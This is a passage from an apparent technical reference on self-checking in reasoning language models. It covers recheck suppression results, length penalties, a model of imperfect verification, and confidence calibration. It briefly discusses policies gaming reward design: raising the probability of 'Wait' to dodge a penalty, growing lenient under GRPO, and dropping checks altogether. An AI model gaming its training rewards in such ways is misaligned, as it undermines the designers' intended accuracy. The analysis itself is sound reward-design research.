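That alone doesn't make the rechecks unnecessary. If one recheck in ten corrects a mistake that would have made the final answer wrong, rechecking adds 0.1 to the average reward, twice the 0.05 penalty in the earlier example. A better test is to remove the checks and measure the change in accuracy.

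Long and colleagues did this with a small classifier that spots the sentence where a recheck begins. The system then looks up the 30 most similar cases among 10,000 past rechecks. If more than 80% of them were unneeded, it inserts a sentence telling the model to move on. These are averages over five mathematics tests:

| Model | No suppression | Every recheck suppressed | Only rechecks that seem unneeded |
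|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6%, 11% shorter | 81.4%, 9% shorter |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 66.7% | 64.2%, 11% shorter | 65.8%, 8% shorter |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2%, 13% shorter | 83.5%, 9% shorter |

The abstract gives a saving of up to 20.3% with accuracy maintained. In the detailed results, that figure comes from suppressing every recheck on MATH500, which lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Selective suppression saved at most 16.8%.

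Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, found a signal that takes less compute. When a reflection only reaffirmed what came before, the model had usually given the reflection's first word, such as "Wait", a lower probability than in other reflections, so it could easily have continued without reflecting. Blocking "Wait" whenever its probability was low shortened the outputs of five models by 8.4% to 18.7%, with nearly the same accuracy.

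They also looked at models that others had already trained to be brief. On some questions, these models still gave longer answers than before, often because they reaffirmed a result that was already right. A general length penalty had shortened the solving but left some of the unnecessary checks.

Both methods act while a trained model is answering. They are not rewards and don't change the model's weights, though Liu and colleagues also combined theirs with length-based training, which halved the smallest model's output. Their results still give some idea of how large a length penalty should be. In Long and colleagues' results, the rechecks that selective suppression kept added about 6 points of accuracy per 1,000 tokens on all three models (this reference's calculation). A penalty well below 0.06 per 1,000 tokens should therefore leave such checks worthwhile on average and still discourage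 those that add nothing. REA-RL's length reward deducts up to 1 across the gap between the shortest and longest rollouts. If that gap is 1,000 tokens, the penalty is about 17 times too high.

Turning either signal into a reward would be harder. If training penalized an unlikely "Wait", the policy could avoid the penalty by making the word more likely. Labels from past rechecks would be a better basis for a reward, with larger penalties for kinds of checks that rarely find anything. The labels would need updating, because a policy that stops checking a kind of step may start to make mistakes there.

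### When an imperfect check still helps

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, worked out how good a model's checking has to be. In their simplified problem, a solution takes n steps. The model proposes a right step with probability μ, then accepts or rejects it, and a rejected step gets another try. Accepting a wrong step spoils the answer. Let e₋ be the chance of rejecting a right step and e₊ the chance of accepting a wrong one. The step that finally gets through is right with probability

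μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

This is at least μ whenever 1 − e₋ is at least e₊, which gives their condition:

e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1

The model only has to accept right steps more often than wrong ones for checking to raise accuracy, provided it can try as often as it likes. Tries are not free, though. The average number of steps in a successful solution is

n / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

so rejecting right steps makes solutions longer. An example with ten steps and μ = 0.9 shows how much the kind of error matters (the numbers are this reference's own):

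| Checking | e₋ | e₊ | Solutions that end right | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 35% | 10 |
| Fairly accurate | 0.2 | 0.3 | 66% | 13 |
| Accepts too much | 0.2 | 0.6 | 45% | 13 |
| Rejects too much | 0.6 | 0.3 | 45% | 26 |

The last two are equally accurate, but the one that rejects too often takes twice as many steps. With a limit of 20 steps, many of its solutions would not finish. So when computation is limited, reflection helps only if the model rarely rejects correct steps.

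Yu and colleagues trained transformers with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters from scratch to multiply integers and solve Sudoku puzzles. Checking each step and retrying rejected ones raised accuracy on hard problems for the two larger sizes. It failed for the smallest, which rejected too many correct steps in multiplication and couldn't solve hard Sudoku at all.

Yu and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer. In multiplication, accuracy rose on hard problems like those used in training but hardly changed on longer numbers. The models rejected fewer right steps but accepted more wrong ones, so they had become more lenient rather than better at checking. The researchers explain that the models became lenient because false rejections used up the limited number of steps and a general bias toward accepting is easy to learn.

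A penalty for checking would also encourage leniency, because every rejection leads to another penalised attempt. But leniency isn't inevitable. In S2R, the final-answer reward made a language model better at recognising both right and wrong answers.

In another experiment, the small models could skip checks. After GRPO, they checked often, especially on hard problems, if training had sampled their steps with more randomness, but rarely if it had used less. Finding a mistake is useful only if the next attempt is likely to differ, and less randomness makes that less likely.

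### The model has to judge its own chances

During training, a designer can estimate p from the share of rollouts that are correct, as *Apriel-Reasoner* does. After deployment, the only estimate available is the model's own confidence in its answer.

Models often check answers at the wrong times. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that they tend to overthink simple factual questions, where backtracking lowers accuracy. They reason too little about questions such as "What is 6 + 3 in base-7?", where backtracking helps, apparently because the sum looks easy.

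Training can improve the estimate. Zhu and colleagues' models judge each answer from five angles, such as whether the picture supports it, and average the results. The models accepted right answers and rethought wrong ones in 77% to 80% of cases, compared with 69% to 72% for an ordinary self-verification prompt. Training a model's stated confidence with a proper scoring rule serves the same purpose.

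Overconfidence can lose more reward than underconfidence. Suppose ρ = 0.4, δ = 0.02 and each check carries a charge of 0.05. A model that is 95% sure of an answer with a 60% chance of being right will skip a check that would gain 0.098 on average after the charge. A model that is 60% sure of an answer with a 95% chance of being right will make a check that loses 0.049 on average. The overconfident model loses twice as much in this example, and overconfidence is the more common error in the models that Wang, Luo and colleagues examined. (The calculations in this part are this reference's own.)

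If a policy can't tell easy problems from hard ones, a penalty for checking can stop it from checking altogether. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on nine problems out of ten and a 50% chance on the tenth. Checking every answer raises accuracy by 3.9 points on average, which adds less reward than the penalty of 0.05 per check removes. The policy therefore gets the most reward by never checking, even though checking the tenth problem would add almost four times as much reward as the penalty removes.
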